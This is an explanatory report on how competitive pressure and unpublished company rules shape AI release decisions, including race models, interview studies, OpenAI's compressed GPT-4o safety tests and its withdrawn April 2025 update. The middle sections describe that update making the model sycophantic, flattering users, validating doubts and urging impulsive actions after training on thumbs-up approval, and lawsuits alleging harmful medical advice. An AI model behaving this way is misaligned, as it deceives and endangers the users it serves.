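# How competition and unpublished company rules decide the way AI is released and used

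## How release decisions are made and why rivals affect them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. When one of them finishes a model, it decides, mostly alone, whether to release it, when, to whom and for what uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts worked on, notes that there is no established way to check, before a release, whether a developer was right to accept the risks.

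Deployment means putting a model to use, and it includes more than a public launch. A company may first release a model to selected customers, or only to its own staff, which is called internal deployment.

Most large developers publish some account of how they make release decisions. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The stated rule is what a company has publicly said will govern a decision, and the operative rule is what actually settled it, whether or not it was written down. The two are often the same, but when they differ, outsiders tend to find out late, from a leak or a lawsuit.

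### Who takes part, and where the rules are

Research staff train the model and measure what it can do. Safety staff look for dangerous capabilities and try to break the safeguards (red-teaming). Product managers are responsible for the features and launch date, and lawyers check regulation, contracts and the risk of being sued. Executives settle disagreements. A board may make the final decision. At OpenAI, for example, a safety and security commission can veto any model release following the company's restructuring, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. It is unclear how readily the commission would use that power a week before a launch.

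A release decision can depend on several kinds of rule. A safety framework may set a level of capability above which the company must add safeguards. A system card is mainly a record, but if it states what the company requires before release, that statement can become a rule for the next model. Internal guidelines bind staff but are not published. A product metric can also act as a rule, even if nobody intended it to. For example, if a team's quarterly goal is more monthly users, changes that bring in users will tend to be released. Contracts with customers, investors or governments permit some uses and forbid others, and their terms are usually confidential. Sometimes there is no written rule, and an executive decides using their own judgment.

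### Four ways for the stated and the operative rule to part

Suppose outside testers got one week with a new model before its launch, and many people think that was too short. Quite different events could have led to the one-week testing period.

- The company had published no rule on outside testing. An internal guideline allowed one week, and the testers got it. Critics can object to the guideline, if they ever see it, but nobody broke a promise.
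- The company had promised four weeks and did not follow its own rule. This is the plainest case, and the promise and two dates are enough to prove it.
- The company had promised four weeks, then rewrote the rule before it applied, so that by launch day the text promised "a suitable period". It complied with the words in force. Only somebody who kept the old version can see what happened.
- The company had always promised "a suitable period", which left the decision to discretion, and an executive judged that one week was suitable. It is hard to break a rule like this, because the person it should bind also decides what it means.

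The testers had the same week in every case, but the complaint against the company and the remedy differ. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, observes that recent laws give voluntary frameworks legal weight but leave their content and verification to the companies. Such a law attaches consequences to a broken promise, but it does much less about a company that rewrites the promise before breaking it or never promised anything definite. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax or reconsider a safeguard because of what rivals do. This clause is best understood as discretion the company has reserved in advance.

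### Why a company might not publish its rules

Some of the reasons companies have for not publishing their rules are good. A precise description of how a company guards its models helps thieves, and a list of the phrases that trigger a filter helps users evade it. Models also change so fast that a threshold may measure the wrong thing within months, and a company that has published it must then either follow a bad rule or explain publicly why it is dropping it. A published promise also gives regulators and plaintiffs a standard to hold the company to, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less than it intends to do.

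Keeping release rules unpublished also helps a company with something to hide. It prevents embarrassment and comparison with a stricter rival, and it leaves the company free to hurry when a competitor does. Bengio and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can protect intellectual property and the security of the model, but can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that hazardous findings may deserve to stay private, but also cites current and former employees who say that worries about public relations keep some safety work unpublished. The essay describes this evidence as limited and anecdotal. Neither source is specifically about release rules, but the same motives probably apply to them.

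Legal risk is the awkward reason for withholding release rules, because the same fear of liability that leads a careful company to make modest promises will lead a careless one to make empty ones. A workable test is whether the reason a company gives applies to the specific information it withholds. Security can justify hiding how a filter works, but it hardly justifies hiding who may approve a launch or how many weeks testers get, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing either.

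### What ethics staff told researchers

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) distinguish two forms of it in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. In the first, staff may not do what the policy requires. In the second, they do what it requires but this has little effect on the outcome, as when a product is reviewed and then ships just as it would have without the review. A company with the second form can follow all its stated rules, so the problem is hard to see from outside.

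Ali and her co-authors spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. The interviewees met little open hostility, but they lacked authority. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model and had just days left to fix problems. Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers and had no comparable measure of harm. An intern at a firm that depended on user engagement said his job was to find proof that the firm would lose more money if it didn't slow a product down than if it did. He did not think he had seen any such proof while he was there. He also had three managers in three months because the firm kept reorganising, and staff who depend on personal contacts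 lose them each time this happens. Staff who objected anyway took a personal risk. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked whether more formal procedures help. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three running social media. The more mature programmes had a release process with several checkpoints and named approvers, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. This gave ethics staff more influence in negotiations, but product teams still made the final call. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team considered allowing them a selling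 point and continued to do so, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise. Even at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the date recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Ethics staff won some arguments. They won when a lawyer said that a regulation required the change, which in one interviewee's experience settled the matter however unhappy executives were. They also won when they could present the harm as a product defect, and during public scandals. Several of them thought product managers should make the trade-offs and saw their own job as supplying the facts.

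The samples are small, and the researchers recruited largely through LinkedIn and referrals. Many people Ali and colleagues approached refused to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive employers are probably under-represented. Both studies rely on one side's account of a negotiation, and Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately did not recruit from legal and policy teams. The interviewees worked largely on matters such as fairness and harmful content, at a time when safety frameworks were still rare. Their testimony is good evidence that decoupling happens and of how it happens, but it doesn't show how often. Applying it to a frontier developer with a possibly dangerous model is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

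*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) found that product managers see themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by leaders above them, rather than as the gatekeepers that ethics staff describe. The study interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management. The managers thought that only the organisation could support costly steps such as delaying a product. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders showed commitment and the company had principles, although a survey cannot establish that the commitment caused the practices. None of these studies covers executives as a group, so researchers know least about the people who probably decide when to release frontier models.

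Interviewees also mention rivals mostly as background. Some of Ahlawat's interviewees described colleagues racing to put generative AI into their products. Frimpong (2026) goes further in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. He compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition reduces the influence of ethical oversight even where the formal structures stay in place. He may well be right, but his governance documents, public statements and reports of controversies are much less suited to showing that competitive pressure weakened a company's oversight than to establishing that both the pressure and the weakening occurred.

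### The race model

The theoretical case that rivals matter predates these products. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability *s*. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and each other team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds losing as much as a disaster.

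*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes its three information conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The case of full knowledge is the easiest to work through. If the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is better when *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead cannot be safer than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that ceiling is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the ceiling to 0.4. A leader whose lead is at least *e* can choose complete safety and stay ahead.

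Enmity between teams lowers the ceiling on caution. Extra teams also lower it because they bring the runner-up closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and μ, the expected gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. The danger is greatest when μ is small, so that taking risks counts for more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their own surprise, that information increases the danger. In the full-knowledge case, this is because a team that is slightly behind knows exactly how much caution it would have to give up to win.

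The model may apply only partly to product launches. *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the model fits any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. A company deciding how long to test can surely speed up this way, but it is doubtful that the first company to release a chatbot gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, since its users can switch to a competitor next month. The model also gives each team a single choice, whereas companies face the same rivals launch after launch, and this seems to matter for the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for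 them to hold back. The two results may both hold if knowing about a rival tempts a team that chooses only once to take more risk, but reassures a firm that can watch the rival and respond.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race game where an unsafe option offered speed. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Because the players did not answer to boards or regulators, the experiment supports the idea that falling behind encourages unsafe choices but does not show how large the effect would be in a real company.

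### Two firms and a market of 100

This invented example has smaller stakes and is closer to an ordinary release. Two firms are about to launch similar models, and each can test for one week or four. The market is worth 100. If both firms test for the same time, they split it evenly, but if one tests for less time, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Testing for only one week also costs a firm an expected amount *d* in repairs, compensation and lost customers. One firm's payoffs are as follows.

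| | Rival tests four weeks | Rival tests one week |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests four weeks | 50 | 30 |
| Firm tests one week | 70 − *d* | 50 − *d* |

Against a careful rival, haste is the better choice for the firm if 70 − *d* is more than 50. Against a hasty rival, it is the better choice if 50 − *d* is more than 30. Both conditions hold exactly when *d* is below 20, the amount of market that a head start moves. If *d* is 20, the firm is indifferent.

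If *d* = 10, a firm that rushes gets 60 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 30 against a hasty one. Both firms therefore test for one week and get 40 each, although they would get 50 each if both tested for four weeks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm can escape it by being careful alone. If *d* = 25, a firm that rushes gets 45 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 25 instead of 30 against a hasty one. The larger loss from haste leads both firms to test for four weeks, without any agreement between them and without either becoming more virtuous.

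The outcome therefore depends on how much of the cost of the harm falls on the firm. Suppose a hasty launch causes expected harm of 40 to people outside the company, and compensation is the firm's only cost. If courts make it pay a quarter, *d* is 10 and the firm gains by rushing. If they make it pay five eighths, *d* is 25 and the firm does better to wait, although the harm to victims from a hasty launch is the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure: many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They add that existing liability law may not suit the technology, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users. They also say that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage, and that delaying a release for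 further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They see a similar trade-off between countries. They do not estimate the size of the incentive they describe.

Customers can do what courts do not. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which, with some probability, the public finds out that a firm ignored precautions, and the firm then earns nothing. Put that penalty into the example in place of the fixed *d*. Against a careful rival, haste stops paying once the chance of exposure passes two sevenths, about 29%. Against a hasty rival it goes on paying up to 40%, because a firm with a smaller share has less to lose. Between those figures each firm does best by copying the other, so both may settle on care or both on haste, and what each expects of its rival becomes decisive. (This assumes that the customers of a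 disgraced firm leave the market. If they went over to the rival, care would be the better choice on either expectation once the chance of exposure passed 29%.)

### The race to the top

The opposing argument, called the "race to the top", is that customers, above all businesses, want systems that do not embarrass them or leak their data. A developer with a reputation for safety will therefore win contracts, and its rivals will have to copy its precautions to keep up. In the example, this would mean that *d* is already above 20, or that a careful firm loses less than 20 by being slow. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that customers notice and value responsibility, and that weak ethics work was holding products back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing to build AI as capable as people is not even in the racer's own interest,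 because those who favour racing overrate the prize and overlook that it makes opponents race too.

The argument is strongest for defects that a customer can see, and weak where the harm falls on somebody else. In the same interviews, a product manager who worked on fairness said that without legal risk, and with a real downside for the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". A developer would lose business if it leaked a customer's file, but might not if its model helped a stranger build a weapon, at least until that became public.

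*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in repeated anonymous rounds. The experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. These estimates are judgements that the panel could not calibrate against a record of past catastrophes. When the experts assumed pragmatic countermeasures, competition was no longer among the risks above 10%, so they apparently think policy can change competitive incentives.

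Evidence from actual releases would be stronger than theory or opinion. The best evidence for the pessimists would be a dated internal message in which a company shortens its tests and gives a rival's launch as the reason, or a safeguard that a company drops while naming a competitor who lacks it. The best evidence for a race to the top would be customers who leave after a safety failure, buyers who write testing requirements into their contracts, or a burdensome precaution that rivals copy without being legally required to. A company that delays a launch to its own detriment also supports the optimists' case, more so if it keeps its customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but this supports the optimists only modestly because there is little evidence on how well the measures work over time.

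A claim about competition in a share prospectus such as Anthropic's deserves more weight than one in a blog post, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Release timing alone deserves little weight. When two companies release models in the same week, each had a motive to hurry, but a company can also cut its testing short because it is running out of money or because an executive has promised a date.

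## OpenAI's GPT-4o: short safety tests and a flawed update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The model works with text, images and sound, and OpenAI made it the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, and withdrew the update within days. Outsiders know about the launch mainly from anonymous employees and lawsuits. The evidence on the update is better, because OpenAI published its own account of the decision.

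### One week of tests in May 2024

In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The promise was voluntary, and no law enforces it. OpenAI then wrote its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework for risks that could kill many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it.

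The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set, according to three people familiar with the matter. Testers did the evaluations in one week, although employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that they took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough.

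The same representative said that in April he saw that time would be short and spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reads the results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to do so. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

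The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result could have changed what the company released. But OpenAI was apparently not prepared to change the launch date. The Post reports no minimum length for the tests in either the White House commitment or the framework, so OpenAI probably broke no promise about time. It was free to choose the length, and it fitted the tests to the launch date. The employees who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

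Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left the company in February, before the GPT-4o tests, spoke of rushed safety work done to meet shipping dates. Neither remark is specifically about those tests.

### Did Google's conference set the date?

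The claim that competition with Google affected the launch date comes from lawsuits, not from the Post's article. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed the first in August 2025. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the deadline to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, an article on an advocacy site, they say that OpenAI had planned to release the model in late 2024 and that Altman changed the date after learning of Google's plans for 14 May. Tech Policy Press noted that they also allege he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

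OpenAI probably had Google's event in mind when it launched GPT-4o a day earlier, but the timing is weak evidence that the event shortened the tests. A company can pick the day before a rival's event for publicity, and launching on the 13th instead of the 15th removes only two days of testing. Moving a launch from late 2024 to May would remove months. The answer therefore depends on whether OpenAI originally planned to launch in late 2024, and the public evidence for that is an allegation. A dated plan or message could settle the question, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain one.

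### Testing time before and after GPT-4o

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had six months of testing, while testers of o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, had days. The sources attributed the hurry to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central quoted one person who knew the o3 tests as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

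For GPT-4o itself there is a second figure. Fortune (2024) reported nine days, also from unnamed sources.

| Model | Reported testing time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | People who spoke to the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | The Post's sources and OpenAI's own representative |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Nine days | Fortune's sources |
| o3 (2025) | Days | People who spoke to the Financial Times |

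It is clear enough that testing became shorter, but not by how much, because the figures may measure different things. The six months may cover everything from the first experiments with the model to its release, whereas the week in May 2024 covers one set of evaluations. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

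The Financial Times's sources criticised the content of the tests as well as their length. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised material such as biology data), but had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions from before the end of training. A former technical employee called that bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If they were, testing them is a sensible way to start early, but outsiders can't check whether that is true.

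The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, and a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised". These figures cover only OpenAI, so they don't show whether its rivals were also shortening their tests.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published a short explanation of the April 2025 update on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of being truthful or useful. OpenAI wrote that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

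After basic training, ChatGPT's models go through two more training stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of ideal answers. In the second, called reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

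The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

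An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer leads by 8 to 6. One change moves a fifth of the weight to user approval, and the candid answer still leads, by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change that happens to reward the same thing moves another fifth, and the flattering answer then leads by 7.2 to 6.8. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen nothing wrong, because the flattering answer leads only when user approval has more than a third of the weight.

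### The testers' doubts and the decision

Before releasing an update, OpenAI reviewed it in several ways. It tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, and an update that failed them could be blocked. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

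The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance at the time. The company described its choice as either withholding the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions or releasing it based on the numbers. It released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong call.

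*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives further details of how OpenAI tested the update. Engineers had produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going.

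The two accounts seem to conflict over sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The discrepancy matters less because OpenAI accepts that it knew of the doubts and released the model anyway.

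OpenAI had published no rule on whether favourable user data should outweigh the testers' judgement. The people deciding treated the A/B result as the rule, so in practice it became one. This was an odd choice, because OpenAI described the vibe check as a way to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The testers did their part in the process, but it made no difference to the launch, which is the second form of decoupling that Ali and colleagues describe. It is not publicly known who made the choice. OpenAI's account uses only "we", and the Times reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update but did not say that the final decision was his.

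The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this defect. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then judged it partly on thumbs-up data, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. Average ratings are also a poor way to detect rare harm. OpenAI later estimated, from a sample of conversations, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a test of 100,000. If a new version doubled that rate, the average rating would barely change, but another 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would show these signs.

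### How OpenAI withdrew the update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but his *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

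Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update that had embarrassed it, but the version it restored was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI described the restored model as having more balanced behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding.

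### Usage as a target

The Times reported that by April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Turley said in an interview that tracking these figures was controversial when he introduced it in early 2023, because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used a product. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

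OpenAI had some reason to doubt this before the update. In March 2025 it published two studies with the MIT Media Lab, which Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* covered. One analysed more than 4 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users, and the other had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use harms anyone, because lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more. But it does mean that OpenAI was treating an ambiguous result as a good one when, a month later, it saw more users returning each day.

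The clearest link between usage and rivals dates from October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees who had access to it. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The public knows these documents only through the employees' descriptions, but four people's matching accounts of a written message are stronger evidence than one person's memory of a meeting.

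### What the lawsuits add

In November 2025, seven more suits over ChatGPT followed the Raine case, and others have been filed since. Their lawyers make stronger claims about OpenAI's decisions than the press has. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide in July 2025. It alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week because he feared falling behind. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same claim in almost the same words.

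Both complaints support the claim with the remark about the launch party, which they attribute to an employee. The remark comes from one of the Post's anonymous sources, so the newspaper article and the two court filings are not three independent pieces of evidence for a failed process. The word "months" also comes from the plaintiffs. The Post established that the tests took a week but did not report how long OpenAI had originally planned for them.

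The Carrier complaint is also imprecise about dates. It says the April update made GPT-4o more servile by the end of the month, but its example is a reply from 21 April, three days before the rollout began. The HH version therefore cannot have produced that reply. The GG version could have, which would fit Altman's admission but would shift the blame to a release decision in March, about which much less is known.

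Florida's attorney general sued on 1 June 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o's launch and thirteen months after OpenAI withdrew the flawed update. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "has personally chosen" which ChatGPT features go into production, and blames the harm on a quest to win the "AI arms race". Apart from OpenAI's public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", which means that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

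Some of the claims rest on published documents. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her medication, rely on OpenAI's Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and chose not to set one for medical advice, though the document shows only how OpenAI ranked the two rules, not why.

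OpenAI contests the cases. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, according to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter critical of the company. Those arguments address who is responsible for his death, not when or why OpenAI set the launch date.

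The allegations about the launch also don't fully account for the injuries. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. Another month of those tests would probably not have revealed that the model encouraged emotional dependence, although more red-teaming of other kinds might have.

### The rules since May 2025

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This published rule ranks testers' impressions above metrics, reversing the order the company had applied in April. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

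GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns developing over long conversations. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In mid-October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that customers would soon be able to choose its personality. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

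Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new ranking has ever stopped an update, because they cannot inspect an update that was never released. OpenAI can still stop a major release, as it did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. But the May 2025 promise matters most for small updates, which attract less attention, and it includes no rule for whose impressions count or how many testers must object.

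### Competition, error or a missing test

OpenAI was clearly under deadline pressure for the launch, since its own representative described it. Competition is the most likely reason for the deadline, given Google's event and what the Financial Times's sources said about later models, but that is still an inference.

The lack of a sycophancy test explains the flawed update better than competition does. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update mentions a rival or a deadline, and the company considered the change so minor that it had not planned to announce it. OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But a test alone might not have been enough. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but it used the results mainly to track progress, not to block a launch directly. It might therefore have launched the update despite a poor sycophancy score,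 as it did despite the testers' doubts.

Ordinary error also played a part, because the changes interacted in a way nobody had predicted. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistake if it trained its model on user approval and wanted users to return. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces usually support legal liability when a product harms its own customers, but do so less well when buyers know less about the risks than the seller does. GPT-4o does not fit even this second case neatly, since many users gave the flawed responses a thumbs-up.

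Competition may still have contributed by making the number of returning users so important to OpenAI. The Code Orange memo is the best evidence for that, but it was written six months after the update.

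## Safety reports promised to governments and published late or not at all

In 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would run safety tests and publish the results. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a similar promise to the British and South Korean governments. Both promises are voluntary, and neither sets a deadline for reporting on a new model. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model and published its safety report late or not at all.

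### The wording of the promises

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on matters such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

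The White House commitments at first covered a model only if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released the world's second-best model owed no report. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). It probably did so because newcomers such as IBM and Cohere did not lead the industry and would have promised very little under the old wording.

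On 21 May 2024, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risks, unless this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In paragraph VIII, they promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments. These commitments apply to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones.

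Whether a company owes a report can depend on which definition applies. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 80 on some agreed test, and a company whose own best model scores 60 launches one that scores 70. The company owes a report under the September 2023 wording, but not under the July 2023 wording or the Seoul definition. If the industry's best model scores 95 a year later, a new model that scores 85 is exempt under the July 2023 and Seoul definitions, even though it is stronger than the previous year's best. No such agreed test exists, so in practice the company also decides where its model ranks.

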